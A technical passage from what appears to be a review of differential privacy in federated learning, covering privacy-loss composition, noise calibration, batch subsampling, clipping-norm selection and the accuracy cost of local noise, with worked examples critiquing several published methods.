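The simplest rule is basic composition. If one release is (ε₁, δ₁)-private and another is (ε₂, δ₂)-private, the two together are (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂)-private. When both δs are zero, the proof is short. The noise draws are independent, so the probabilities of the two outputs multiply, and the ratio of their joint probabilities under any two possible inputs is at most e^ε₁ · e^ε₂. For 300 steps at ε = 4 and δ = 0.000076, basic composition gives a total ε of 1,200 and a total δ of 0.023.

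Steinke shows that no rule can improve on this sum if δ must be zero. The proof uses a client that adds Laplace noise (a two-sided exponential distribution) to k numbers. The privacy loss reaches its maximum only when all k noise draws are positive, which has probability 2^(−k), or about one in 10⁹⁰ for k = 300. A small δ allows for such rare outputs, so the bound on the privacy loss for the other outputs can be much lower.

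Advanced composition, which Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan published in 2010, uses this fact. For k releases that are each (ε, δ)-private, and any extra allowance δ′, the total δ is kδ + δ′ and the total ε is

ε · √(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

The first term grows with √k instead of k, because losses above and below the average partly cancel. The second term is small only when the per-step ε is small. With k = 300 and δ′ = 0.000076, steps of ε = 0.1 add up to 10.7, compared with 30 under basic composition. Steps of ε = 4 add up to about 64,600, compared with 1,200 under basic composition. At these values of k and δ′, advanced composition helps only if the per-step ε is below about 0.56.

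*Gaussian Differential Privacy* attributes the problem to the (ε, δ) pair, because no single pair can exactly describe what several releases reveal together. So a method that reduces each step to a pair before adding them up loses information at each of the 300 steps.

### Adding up the privacy loss

For Gaussian noise there is an exact rule that avoids this. Suppose first that the 300 gradients did not depend on one another. The client could then place them end to end and release them as one long vector. Two reading histories change each part of the vector by at most Δ, so by Pythagoras' theorem they change the whole by at most √300 · Δ. The noise on each coordinate is still s, so the privacy ratio of the run is √300 · Δ/s. If the ratio varies from step to step, the rule is

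μ_total = √(μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μ_T²).

*Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (2026) states the rule in this form and applies it to the many Gaussian steps of a diffusion model.

In training, each gradient depends on earlier uploads through the model. The rule still holds because the privacy loss of each step, given all earlier uploads, is Gaussian with mean at most μ²/2 and variance at most μ². *Improved Matrix Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2021) derives the rule for T equal steps by adding up these losses. The sum has mean Tμ²/2 and variance Tμ², the same as the loss of one Gaussian release with ratio μ_total = √T · μ. The condition that calibrates a single step then converts μ_total into a total ε.

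Rényi accounting, the method in many software libraries, also works for noise that is not Gaussian and for random batches. It measures the distance between the two output distributions by their Rényi divergence of order α, a number that puts more weight on rare, revealing outputs as α grows. For a Gaussian step this is αμ²/2, and the divergences of successive steps add. For every α above 1, the run then satisfies

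ε = α · μ_total²/2 + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1),

and the accountant picks the α that makes ε smallest. *Three Variants of Differential Privacy* (2020) gives the result in closed form, which in this notation is μ_total²/2 + μ_total · √(2 ln(1/δ)).

The table applies all four rules to 300 steps with Δ = 2C, a per-step δ of 0.000076 and noise from the classical formula.

| Rule | Total ε when each step has ε = 4 | Total ε when each step has ε = 0.1 | Total δ |
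|---|---|---|---|
| Basic composition | 1,200 | 30 | 0.023 |
| Advanced composition | 64,600 | 10.7 | 0.023 |
| Rényi accounting | 192 | 1.8 | 0.000076 |
| Exact Gaussian rule | 182 | 1.3 | 0.000076 |

Converting the Rényi divergence into ε and δ loosens the bound a little, and trying too few values of α can loosen it more. The best α for the first column is 1.28, but the accountant of Zhou and colleagues tries only whole numbers from 2 to 64, so it would give an ε of 257, which is still a valid upper bound.

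*The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) gives a separate bound for repeated Gaussian releases, which comes to about 201 in the first column.

### The recommender's total

At a reported ε of 4, the recommender's noise multiplier σ is 2.20, so one step has μ = 0.908 and the run has μ_total = 0.908 × 17.3 ≈ 15.7. At the δ that Lim and colleagues chose, the total ε is about 182. The same calculation for their other settings gives:

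| Reported ε per step | σ used | Total μ | Total ε | σ needed to make the reported ε the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.20 | 15.7 | 182 | 33.7 |
| 8 | 1.10 | 31.4 | 613 | 19.1 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 39.3 | 921 | 16.0 |

With an ε of 182, an output can be about 10⁷⁹ times as likely under one reading history as under another, so the formal guarantee for the run is practically meaningless. Lowering the total ε to 4 would require raising the noise from 2.2C to about 34C, a 15-fold increase. Lim and colleagues tested nothing above 2.2C.

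These figures describe the average user. Someone with 100 saved articles takes three steps per round and 900 in the run, so their total ε is 473 instead of 182. People who use the service most therefore get the weakest guarantee.

The totals are for the worst case, in which two histories give opposite clipped gradients at every step. If the clipped gradients were only 0.1C apart at each step, an operator who knew both sequences and thought the two histories equally likely would guess the true history at most 65% of the time after 300 rounds. At 0.5C apart, the limit is 97.5%. The guarantee has to hold for every pair of histories, so it cannot rely on the gradients being close.

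The paper on federated fault classification by Hernandez and colleagues shows how to report both the per-round and total ε, with each on its own axis of the main accuracy plot. For 150 rounds at a per-round ε of 0.2 and δ = 0.00001, their formula gives a total ε of 2.55. The exact Gaussian rule gives 2.02 for the same noise.

### Working backwards from a total budget

Calibration for a whole run reverses the exact rule. The designer picks a total μ, or finds the one that matches the desired ε and δ, and solves √T · Δ/s = μ for the noise:

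s = Δ · √T / μ.

The function `smallest_s` from the section on single-step noise also finds the noise needed for a whole run if the sensitivity is multiplied by √T. With C = 1 and T = 300, the call `smallest_s(2 * 300**0.5, 4, 5551**-1.1)` returns about 33.7.

Auddy and colleagues set their noise this way, at 2B√K/(μn). Here K iterations replace T, and the sensitivity is 2B/n for one record among n, where B limits a gradient's length. For the recommender's client-level guarantee, the formula has no n.

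The formula requires K before training starts, because the noise in the first round depends on how many rounds will follow. In the error bound of Auddy and colleagues, the model's remaining distance to the solution shrinks geometrically with K, but the noise term grows in proportion to K. In their simulations of two regression models, the error first fell as K increased and then rose again.

A designer can also divide the budget unevenly, since any set of per-round ratios whose squares sum to μ² gives the same total guarantee. Suppose the recommender had a total ε of 4 and allocated three quarters of μ² to the last 100 rounds. Its noise would be about 55C in the first 200 rounds and 22C in the last 100, instead of 34C throughout.

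Auddy and colleagues use such a split in their method, FedHybrid. Each client first trains alone with noise and uploads one model. The server averages these models, and ordinary rounds with noised gradients follow. Each stage gets half of μ², which makes its noise √2 times as large as it would be with the whole budget. But the second stage starts close to the solution, so the number of rounds it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of clients. From a cold start, it would grow with the logarithm of the total number of records. For 100 clients with 10,000 records each, these logarithms are 4.6 and 13.8.

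### Random batches

Under a record-level guarantee, a client that draws its batches at random can use amplification by subsampling. In Poisson sampling, each record enters a batch independently with probability q. Let P₀ be the output distribution of a step when a particular record is not in the batch, and P₁ the distribution when it is. An observer who does not know the batch sees a mixture of the two. If the step is (ε, δ)-private, then for any set of outputs

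(1 − q)P₀ + qP₁ ≤ (1 + q(e^ε − 1)) · P₀ + qδ.

The step is therefore differentially private with ε′ = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)) and δ′ = qδ, and the same bound holds with the two inputs exchanged. At q = 0.0256, ε = 1 gives ε′ ≈ 0.043.

Over many steps, the total approaches that of a single Gaussian release, as *Gaussian Differential Privacy* proves for long compositions in general. For small q its ratio is approximately

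μ_total ≈ q · √(T(e^(μ²) − 1)).

Take a hospital with 5,000 records that trains for 50 rounds, with five passes through its data in each round and batches of about 128. That makes 9,750 steps. Suppose each step has μ = 0.5 for a record in the batch, compared with a blank one in its place, and δ is 0.00001. The total depends heavily on what the client may assume:

| Assumption | Total μ | Total ε |
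|---|---|---|
| The record could be in every batch | 49.4 | 1,430 |
| The record is in exactly one batch per pass, and the server may know which | 7.9 | 64 |
| Poisson sampling, and the batches stay secret | about 1.35 | about 6 |

The last row is an approximation, so a published guarantee needs an accountant that computes a true upper bound.

The gain in that row requires that the batches stay secret and that the sampling match the analysis. A client that logs its batch indices to the server loses the amplification. Many training programs shuffle the data once per pass and split it into batches, so every record appears exactly once in each pass. The Poisson formula does not apply to that procedure, but the middle row does if the client carries no private state between steps.

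The recommender gains no privacy from random batches. The average user's examples all fit into one batch, so every round uses all of their saved articles. The client-level guarantee also compares whole reading histories, so hiding whether one record was in the batch does not help when every record may change.

Many federated systems train on a random subset of clients in each round. This can improve the guarantee against an outsider who sees only the resulting models and does not know who took part. The server's operator does know, because the server chooses the clients and receives their uploads. Zhou and colleagues therefore claim no amplification and add up the privacy losses over the rounds that a client joined.

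### Fixed-size batches and a separate total for each client

Poisson sampling produces batches of varying size, which Behnia and colleagues argue causes memory problems on small machines. They cite memory use between 7 and 21 GB for a dataset of 20,000 records and an average batch of 120. A hospital with an ordinary graphics card might drop out of training, and the shared model would then fit its patients less well. Their privacy accountant, L-RDP, adapts Rényi accounting to fixed-size batches.

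L-RDP keeps a separate total for each client, which is the sum of the Rényi divergences of the updates that client has sent. Rounds the client missed add nothing to it. The server may call on a client at irregular times, and the client's data may change between calls. In the recommender, a phone that joined only 40 of the 300 rounds would have a total ε of 37 instead of 182.

Fixed batches increase the privacy loss of each step, because a record can enter a full batch only by replacing another, which can change the sum of clipped gradients by 2C instead of C. The bound of Behnia and colleagues therefore treats the noise as half its actual size. In their experiments, L-RDP needed about twice as much noise as two accountants for Poisson sampling from Opacus, Meta's library for private training. One uses Rényi accounting, and the other, PRV, numerically computes the distribution of the total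 privacy loss.

The memory experiment used the image dataset CIFAR-10, with 30,000 images per client and batches of 128. Training with L-RDP used a constant 14 GB, while training with the Poisson accountants used up to 46 GB. Varying batch size probably does not explain all of that gap. Under Poisson sampling, the batch size here has a standard deviation of about 11, so batches above 175, only 37% more than 128, should be very rare. Software can also cap memory under Poisson sampling by processing a large batch in pieces, summing the clipped gradients, and adding noise once.

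For accuracy, Behnia and colleagues trained image models and the language model BERT with ten clients, at total ε values from 2 to 10. At ε = 10 they report:

| Task | L-RDP | Poisson accountants |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, photographs | 83.5% | 84.1% |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 96.4% | 96.8–97.2% |
| EMNIST, handwritten characters | 89.7% | 89.7–89.9% |
| QQP, duplicate questions | 85.8% | 86.8–86.9% |
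| SST2, sentiment of sentences | 88.4% | 89.4–89.7% |

Behnia and colleagues put the loss at around 1%, which fits this table. At ε = 6 it was larger, about 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 2 points on QQP. Noise had little effect on some of these tasks. On EMNIST, for example, the private models came within half a point of the non-private one even at ε = 2. Neither experiment measures whether lower memory use keeps more clients in training, which was the method's purpose.

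### Noise at every step or once per upload

A client that takes K local steps per round can either add noise to every gradient or train without noise and add it once to the clipped total change in its model. We can use the exact rule to compare these options for a client-level guarantee over R rounds.

If the client adds noise at every step, the run has RK releases, so each needs noise with standard deviation s = 2C√(RK)/μ. The sum of K such draws has standard deviation 2CK√R/μ, and the sum of K clipped gradients has length at most KC. If the client instead adds noise once per upload, it clips the total change to some length C′ and adds noise with standard deviation 2C′√R/μ. Leaving the learning rate aside, the largest possible signal in both cases is μ/(2√R) times the standard deviation of the noise.

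The difference comes from how closely the local gradients align. If ten gradients of length C point in unrelated directions, their sum has a length of about 3.2C. A client that adds noise once can set C′ to 3.2C and needs 3.2 times less noise than one that adds it at every step. It also computes its local gradients on models that don't contain its own fresh noise. Adding noise once per upload is therefore usually better for phones.

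Hospitals with a record-level guarantee should usually add noise at every step, because per-example clipping in batches of B divides the sensitivity of each step by B. Clipping the total change instead loses that reduction. With B = 100 and C′ = KC, a single noise draw per upload would have to be 100 times as large as the combined noise of the K steps.

van Dijk, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Asynchronous Federated Learning with Reduced Number of Rounds and with Differential Privacy*, try to combine the two. Their clients clip each example's gradient, sum many of them, and add one draw of noise per round. The rounds grow longer as training proceeds, so that the number of rounds rises only with about the square root of the number of gradients. Fewer rounds mean fewer noise draws and less noise in total.

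But the published algorithm updates the local model after each gradient without adding noise, and sets its noise as if one changed record could change the sum of the gradients by at most C. A changed record can also shift the local model, which can change each later gradient in the round by up to 2C. The noise would match the sensitivity if the client computed all gradients of a round at the same starting model.

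### When the server sees only the last of several noisy steps

The exact rule counts the privacy loss from every noised step, even if the client uploads only the result of K steps. Hiding the intermediate steps can reduce the total privacy loss when the training problem is simple enough.

In a model with one parameter, each step might close 10% of the distance to the best value and add noise. If one record affects only the first step, its influence on the parameter shrinks by 10% with every later step while noise accumulates, so after ten more steps the privacy ratio is 16% of its original value. If the record affects every step, its influence accumulates, but the same 10% shrinkage limits the total. The ratio for the final parameter never exceeds 4.4μ, whereas the exact rule for 300 visible steps gives 17.3μ.

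Feldman, Mironov and colleagues proved a general form of the first effect for convex losses, which have no separate valleys, in *Privacy Amplification by Iteration* (2018). Altschuler and Talwar showed in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) that for smooth convex losses on a bounded set of parameters, the total privacy loss stops growing after a certain number of steps.

Neural networks do not meet these conditions. Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, constructed non-convex losses for which the final model reveals as much as all the intermediate ones. A client that trains a neural network should therefore count every noised step in full. The possible saving is limited in federated training anyway, because the server sees the result of every round and only the steps within a round stay hidden. The average user of the recommender takes one step per round and so has no hidden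 steps.

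## How should the clipping norm be chosen?

The privacy guarantee depends on the noise multiplier σ and not on the clipping norm C, because the noise standard deviation s = σC is proportional to C. The choice of C therefore affects only accuracy, as long as it doesn't depend on private data.

### Clipping error against noise

If C is too small, clipping distorts the gradient. If C is longer than the gradient, a further increase adds noise without preserving any more signal. For a gradient g with d coordinates, the expected squared distance between g and its clipped, noised version is

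max(‖g‖ − C, 0)² + d·σ²·C².

The first term is the clipping bias, and the second is the noise variance summed over all coordinates. Suppose g has length 10, d = 4 and σ = 1:

| C | Clipping bias | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 4 | 85 |
| 2 | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| 5 | 25 | 100 | 125 |
| 10 | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| 20 | 0 | 1,600 | 1,600 |

The best value is C = ‖g‖/(1 + dσ²), which is 2 here. In a large model dσ² is huge, so the formula gives a C close to zero. For the average of all 5,551 uploads in the recommender at a stated ε of 4, it gives about ‖g‖/760, even if every user had the same gradient. The formula is too pessimistic for training because it counts any shortening of the gradient as an error, although a higher learning rate can undo the shortening.

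### Why C and the learning rate act as one parameter

A more useful measure is the signal-to-noise ratio, which Lim and colleagues define as min(‖g‖, C) · cos φ / (σC), where φ is the angle between the client's gradient and the direction in which the model should move. Raising C above ‖g‖ lowers the ratio. When C is smaller than ‖g‖, it cancels out and the ratio is cos φ/σ, so clipping harder does not reduce the ratio for a single client.

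If every gradient is longer than C, the client's update is

−ηC · (g/‖g‖ + σz),

where η is the learning rate and z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. Only the product ηC matters. Two of the settings that Lim and colleagues list, C = 0.1 with η = 0.1 and C = 0.01 with η = 1, would therefore change the article table in the same way if all gradients were longer than 0.1. With Adam, C drops out almost entirely, because Adam divides each step by an estimate that is itself proportional to C. Lim and colleagues report accuracy at each ε but not the C that produced it.

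### When clients' gradients differ

Clipping harder has a drawback when the server averages gradients of different lengths. Suppose two hospitals train a model with one parameter, x. Hospital A holds a quarter of the records and has loss (x − 8)²/2. Hospital B holds the rest and has loss x²/2. If the server weights the hospitals by their number of records, the best x is 2.

At x = 1 the gradients are −7 and 1, and their weighted average is −1, so x should rise. Clipping with C = 1 changes the gradients to −1 and 1, and their weighted average to 0.5, so x falls instead. It stops at 1/3, where the weighted average of the clipped gradients is zero.

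With two equally weighted clients, clipping can shrink the average gradient to zero and stall training, but it cannot reverse the average's direction. Three clients are enough for a reversal. Chen, Wu and Hong (2020), in *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD*, use three training examples with losses (x + 3)²/2, (x + 3)²/2 and (x − 9)²/2. The average loss is lowest at x = 1, but with C = 1 the model drifts to −2.5.

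Averaging over more clients reduces the noise but not the clipping bias, so the best C grows with the number of clients.

*Understanding Clipping for Federated Learning* measures the bias from clipping without any noise, with C set to half the average length of a client's update. For the image network AlexNet on handwritten characters, clipping reduced accuracy by 0.2 percentage points when clients held similar data and by 3.6 points when they did not. On CIFAR-10, the reductions were 4.8 and 7.3 points. The loss was negligible for some other networks, whose clients produced similar updates even from different data.

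Clipping can also help when clients train for many steps between rounds. In one of the paper's examples, three clients have a joint optimum at x = 0. If each client trains to its own optimum in every round, the unclipped average settles at 1.44 and the clipped one at 0.67, because clipping limits the influence of the most distant client. With a single step per round, however, the unclipped model reaches 0 and the clipped one stops at 0.5.

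### Convergence results

Chen and colleagues proved that clipping slows training but does not misdirect it if the gradients are spread symmetrically around their average. In two small image networks that they trained privately, the gradients were lopsided at the start and became more symmetric during training. These were gradients of single examples from one pooled dataset, and the gradients of clients with different data need not be symmetric. They also propose adding Gaussian noise before clipping to make the distribution more symmetric. The bias from clipping falls with the square of that noise's scale, but the extra noise slows training and provides no privacy by itself.

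Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023) show in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* that if one computer clips the exact gradient of the whole loss, training still reaches the solution, because the gradient eventually becomes shorter than C and is no longer clipped. If it instead clips random gradients with a typical spread ν around their average, training can stall while the true gradient still has a length of about min(ν, ν²/C). A smaller learning rate does not help, and they prove that this bound cannot be improved.

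The ν²/C bound follows from how much clipping removes. A gradient of length t, longer than C, loses t − C, which is at most t²/(4C). At the best solution, where the average gradient is zero, the mean of t² is ν², so the average bias is at most ν²/(4C). With ν = 2, raising C from 10 to 100 reduces ν²/C from about 0.4 to 0.04 but makes the privacy noise ten times larger. In federated training, ν includes the differences between clients, which larger batches do not reduce.

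Recent work still treats this as a difficulty. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that convergence proofs for private training with differing clients often assume either that gradients are bounded or that C is large enough that clipping never happens. *Tackling Privacy Heterogeneity in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026) adds that the clipping error also depends on which clients the server selects. Error feedback, described earlier, removes the bias but requires keeping raw vectors on the client.

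### Trying a grid of fixed values

The simplest method is to train with several values of C and keep the best. Lim and colleagues try five. On a public benchmark, the only drawback is the extra computing time. In a deployment, each run would release another 300 gradients from every user. Five runs at a stated per-step ε of 4 would raise the privacy ratio of everything a user releases from 15.7 to 35.2, and the total ε from 182 to about 750. To keep the total ε at 182, each of the five runs would need √5, or about 2.2, times as much noise.

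With a trusted server, some selection methods reduce the privacy loss from tuning by publishing only the winning run. They do not help against a server that receives the uploads from every run. *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping* (Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues, 2019) recommends tuning on public data that resemble the private data instead.

### Tracking a quantile of update lengths

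Andrew and colleagues also give a method that adjusts C during training, so that a chosen share of clients, usually half, falls below it. Each round has four steps:

1. Each client clips its update to the current C. It also sends one bit, which is 1 if the update was already shorter than C.
2. The server adds the bits, adds Gaussian noise to the sum, and divides by the expected number of clients. The result b estimates the share of unclipped updates.
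3. The server replaces C with C · exp(−0.2 · (b − 0.5)).
4. The next round uses the new C.

If every client is clipping, the unclipped fraction b is near 0 and the clipping norm C grows by about 10% per round, so it rises tenfold in about 25 rounds. C depends on the data only through a noised count, so it needs no further protection. With 100 clients per round and noise of standard deviation 5 on the count, the updates need only 0.5% more noise to keep the same guarantee.

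Andrew and colleagues found that clipping at the median matched the best fixed C chosen in hindsight on five of six federated tasks. On the sixth, predicting tags for Stack Overflow questions, which favoured very strong clipping, it scored 51.5 against 56.1 for the best fixed C. Typical update lengths ranged from 0.22 to 135 across the six tasks, so a C that suits one task is a poor guide to the right C for another.

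The count uses little of the privacy budget because a trusted server adds the noise once. Under local privacy, each client must add noise to its own bit. To estimate the share equally well from 5,551 clients, each would add noise of standard deviation 3.7. The bit would then have a privacy ratio of 0.27, and keeping the step's overall ratio at 0.91 would take about 5% more noise on the gradient. With only 100 clients per round, the same accuracy would require noise of standard deviation at most 0.5 on each bit, which gives the bit a ratio of at least 2, more than twice the gradient's.

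Clipping at the median also doesn't remove the bias caused by differences between clients. The median shrinks as the gradients shrink, so clipping never stops. In Chen and colleagues' example with three losses, clipping at the median takes the model to −3, even further from the optimum at 1 than a fixed C of 1 does. *On the Convergence of DP-SGD with Adaptive Clipping* (2024) analyses the convergence of quantile clipping, which it describes as largely unexplored despite the method's practical success.

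A server could instead adjust C using past updates. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) do this in *An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework* and report more stable training and higher accuracy on three image datasets. If the server uses only noised uploads, the adjustment is post-processing and causes no additional privacy loss. But the noise can hide the gradient lengths completely. In the recommender, estimating the users' average squared gradient length from their uploads would give a standard error of about 86C², while the true value after clipping is at most C².

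### Normalising every gradient

*Automatic Clipping* (2022) removes the need to choose C by dividing each example's gradient by its own norm. The sensitivity is the same as with a clipping norm of 1, and only the learning rate is left to tune. The paper proves that, if no example's gradient points against the sum of all the gradients, this choice of clipping factors maximizes the alignment between the clipped sum and the true sum.

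Clients with different data easily violate that condition. Normalising gives a client whose gradient is almost zero the same influence as one whose gradient is very large. In the example of the two hospitals, it moves x to 0, the optimum of hospital B alone. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* gives an example of two clients whose normalised gradients cancel, so the model never leaves its starting point. A gradient of exactly zero also needs a special rule, such as adding a small constant to the length.

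### A norm for each layer

Clipping each layer to its own norm changes the direction of the whole gradient. *Exploring the Limits of Differentially Private Deep Learning with Group-wise Clipping* (2022) finds that fixed norms for each layer give lower accuracy than one norm for the whole gradient. Adapting each layer's norm to track a quantile of its gradient norms recovers the lost accuracy. The private counts used for this tracking take 1% to 10% of the privacy budget for all layers together.

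The noise must match the combined sensitivity, √(C₁² + … + C_L²). Ranaweera and colleagues print this formula without the squares on the norms. For ten layers with clipping norms of 10, their version gives 10 instead of 31.6, so the noise would be less than a third of what the guarantee requires. With norms of 0.1, the client would add about three times the required noise.

### A norm for each privacy budget: PAC-DP

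In PAC-DP, the method of Zhou and colleagues, clients may choose different values of ε, and each client's clipping norm C depends on its ε. A client with a smaller ε needs a larger noise multiplier, so it should use a smaller C.

Before training, the server simulates private training on public or synthetic data for many pairs of ε and clipping norm C. It then records the best C for each ε and fits a curve F(ε) through these points. During training, a client uses C = F(ε) · λ(t). The factor λ(t) is 1 for the first 60% of the rounds and then falls smoothly to 0.1, because gradients usually shrink late in training. C depends only on ε and the round number, so it reveals nothing about the client's records.

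Zhou and colleagues report that PAC-DP reaches 94.3% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.1, against 58.1% and 49.7% for two methods that track quantiles. PAC-DP started from a C tuned in simulation, while the other two used heuristic starting values, so tuning may explain some of the gap. As shown earlier, the stated ε is also too low when neighbouring datasets differ by replacing a record.

The comparison with fixed norms is less one-sided. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1, PAC-DP and a fixed C of 5 both took 9 rounds to reach 30% accuracy, while a fixed C of 1 took 15. According to the fitted curve, PAC-DP's C was about 1.2 in those rounds. Raising C from 1 to 1.2 is unlikely to save six rounds when raising it from 1.2 to 5 makes no difference, so variation between runs may explain part of the result.

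The curves also depend on the data. At ε = 1 the fitted C is 7.9 for MNIST and 2.4 for CIFAR-10, so a poorly matched public dataset could make C wrong by a factor of three. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the curve can extend to ε outside the simulated range, but their MNIST curve, −5.52ε² + 12.07ε + 1.40, peaks near ε = 1.1 and becomes negative above 2.3, where it no longer gives a usable norm.

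### Thresholds computed from private data

Some methods let each client set C from its own raw gradients. The noise is then proportional to C, which is now private, and the server can estimate C from the size of the noise, just as it can work out a client's number of local steps. With a layer of 10,000 weights, the server can estimate C to within about 0.7%.

Wei, Jammine and Nait-Abdesselam (2026) present such a scheme in *An Adaptive Gradient Clipping and Noise Injection Mechanism*. In every round, each client sets each layer's C to the median length of its records' gradients in that layer. It then clips those gradients to C, sums them, and adds Laplace noise of scale C/ε. The proof treats C as fixed, and the scheme allocates no privacy budget to computing it.

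The guarantee fails if C can change with the data. Suppose a client sets C to the median gradient length and has 1,001 records, 501 with gradients of length 1 and 500 with gradients of length 100. Replacing one short gradient with a long one raises C from 1 to 100. The other long gradients are then 100 times longer after clipping, so the sum can move much further than the proof allows.

The noise scale also grows 100-fold, from b = C/ε to 100b. The probability ratio between the two versions at an output y grows roughly as e^(0.99|y|/b), which has no upper bound, so no finite ε can satisfy the δ = 0 guarantee that Wei and colleagues claim. Even a 1% change in the noise scale makes the ratio unbounded. With typical data, one record moves the median only slightly, so in practice the output may leak little about a single record.

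Their experiment uses synthetic data in which the label is exactly x₁ + x₂ + 1. A model can fit such data perfectly, which real data rarely allow, and its gradient is then zero on every record. The median and the noise therefore both shrink towards zero as the fit improves. This probably explains much of the improvement in R² (the share of variance explained) from 0.967 with a fixed threshold to 0.9996. The experiment also uses ε = 0.1 for each layer in each round, which adds up to at least 227 over the 2,270 rounds under basic composition.

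Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Convergence on Differential Privacy based Federated Learning*, likewise set each layer's clipping norm C from the median length of the client's unclipped gradients and scale the Gaussian noise to C. They track the privacy loss of the noised gradients but don't describe a privacy budget for the median.

The leak is much worse under a client-level guarantee, because two users' gradients can have very different lengths. If the recommender's users set C this way, a 1% difference between two users' values of C would add about 87 to the average privacy loss of a single upload, because each of the 869,376 coordinates reveals something about the noise scale.

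A hospital with a record-level guarantee can repair such a scheme by counting how many of its records have gradients shorter than the current C, adding noise to the count, and adjusting C for the next round as Andrew and colleagues do. Replacing one record changes the count by at most 1. With 2,000 records, noise of standard deviation 100 gives the estimated share of records below C a standard error of only 5 percentage points, and the count's privacy ratio is 0.01 per round. The hospital must include these counts in its total privacy loss, but they add almost nothing to it.

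## How much accuracy does local noise cost, and what reduces the cost?

Moderate noise on each coordinate produces a very long noise vector when an upload has many coordinates. In Lim and colleagues' recommender, each upload has 13,584 × 64 = 869,376 coordinates, so the length of the noise vector is about √869,376, or 932, times the per-coordinate standard deviation s. At a stated per-step ε of 4, s is 2.2C, so the noise is about 2,050 times as long as the longest possible clipped gradient. Averaging the uploads of all 5,551 users divides the length of the noise by about 75.

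| Stated ε per step | Noise length, one upload | Noise length, average of 5,551 uploads | Noise length if a trusted server adds it once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,054C | 27.6C | 0.37C |
| 8 | 1,027C | 13.8C | 0.19C |
| 10 | 822C | 11.0C | 0.15C |

The average gradient is also much shorter than C, because users save different articles. An average user's gradient touches about 180 of the 13,584 rows. If all articles were equally popular and all contributions to a row had the same length and direction, the average gradient would have length √(180/13,584) · C, or 0.115C. The noise on the average is about 240 times that length.

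Training can still make progress because the noise spreads over all 869,376 directions. Along the direction of the average gradient, its standard deviation is only 0.03C, about a quarter of the gradient's length. The noise does harm by moving the article table at random in the other directions. If the server only averaged, 300 rounds of a steady gradient would move the table by 35ηC in the right direction, while the noise would move it by about 480ηC in random ones.

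### The gap between local and central noise

The simplest case is estimating an average. Suppose n clients each hold a vector with d coordinates and length at most C. For a privacy ratio μ under a client-level guarantee, each client adds noise with standard deviation 2C/μ. The noise in the average then has an expected squared length of

4dC²/(nμ²).

A trusted server can add noise once, to the average. Changing one client's vector moves the average by at most 2C/n, so the expected squared length is

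4dC²/(n²μ²),

which is n times smaller.

Even without noise, the average of n clients' gradients differs from the population average by a squared distance of up to C²/n. Central noise shrinks faster than this sampling error, so with enough clients it hardly matters. Local noise shrinks at the same rate as the sampling error, so it stays at least 4d/μ² times as large no matter how many clients join. For one step of the recommender at a stated ε of 4, that factor is about 4.2 million, so it would take at least that many noised uploads to match the accuracy of one user's gradient without noise.

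No other kind of noise closes this gap. In *Minimax Optimal Procedures for Locally Private Estimation*, Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright proved that for ε up to 1, every locally private method reduces the effective sample size for such averages from n to at most about nε²/d. This bound depends on n and d in the same way as the Gaussian calculation.

Auddy and colleagues extend the comparison to training with a record-level guarantee. Their bounds apply to strongly convex losses, and μ covers everything a client releases during the run. With N records spread evenly over m clients, the best achievable squared error in the d parameters is, up to constants and logarithms,

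d/N + m·d²/(N²μ²).

The first term is the sampling error, and the second is the error added by privacy. They prove that no iterative private federated method can do much better, and that repeatedly averaging noised gradients comes close to this limit. If one trusted party holds all the data, the privacy term no longer contains the factor m.

With a million records, 1,000 parameters and μ = 1, the sampling error is 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the records are split evenly among ten hospitals, local noise adds a privacy error of 0.00001, which is negligible. If they are split among a thousand clinics, it adds 0.001, which doubles the total error. If they are split among a million phones with one record each, it adds 1, a thousand times the sampling error. Local noise therefore reduces accuracy far more when each client is an individual than when each is a large organisation.

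Kim and colleagues show that the training loss remaining after T iterations is at most proportional to (1 + dσ²)/T, where σ is the noise multiplier of the averaged update. Keeping the total privacy guarantee fixed requires σ² to grow in proportion to T, so more iterations do not reduce the noise term dσ²/T.

Tighter accounting reduces the noise without requiring more trust. In an example by Kim and colleagues with 100 users, 10,000 parameters, 70,000 iterations and a total ε of 0.3, their accountant bounds the remaining loss at 0.039. For the same setting, an older accountant gives a bound of 0.093 and advanced composition gives 4.5.

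### What the recommender loses

Lim and colleagues test recommendations of new articles that nobody saved during training. Their main measure, Recall@10, is the share of a user's saved test articles that appear in the top ten recommendations. On CiteULike, a random ranking of the 2,378 test articles would score about 0.004.

They compare their method, PMFRec, with IFedNCF, an earlier recommender that adds a penalty (a regulariser) to each client's training. The penalty pulls the client's article table towards one the server computes from article features. A hybrid keeps the regulariser but uses PMFRec's representations.

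| Dataset | Method | No noise | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteULike | IFedNCF | 0.2774 | 0.0928 | 0.1556 | 0.1785 |
| CiteULike | Hybrid | 0.2954 | 0.1088 | 0.1734 | 0.1743 |
| CiteULike | PMFRec | 0.2929 | 0.2274 | 0.2381 | 0.2432 |
| XING-5000 | IFedNCF | 0.1429 | 0.0410 | 0.0538 | 0.0585 |
| XING-5000 | Hybrid | 0.1695 | 0.0397 | 0.0717 | 0.0833 |
| XING-5000 | PMFRec | 0.1530 | 0.0858 | 0.0963 | 0.0992 |

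At a per-step ε of 4, PMFRec loses 22% of its recall on CiteULike and 44% on XING-5000, while IFedNCF loses 67% and 71%. The hybrid is the best of the three on both datasets without noise, but at ε = 4 it performs at most half as well as PMFRec. These losses are for a per-step guarantee, and a total ε of 4 would need about 15 times as much noise.

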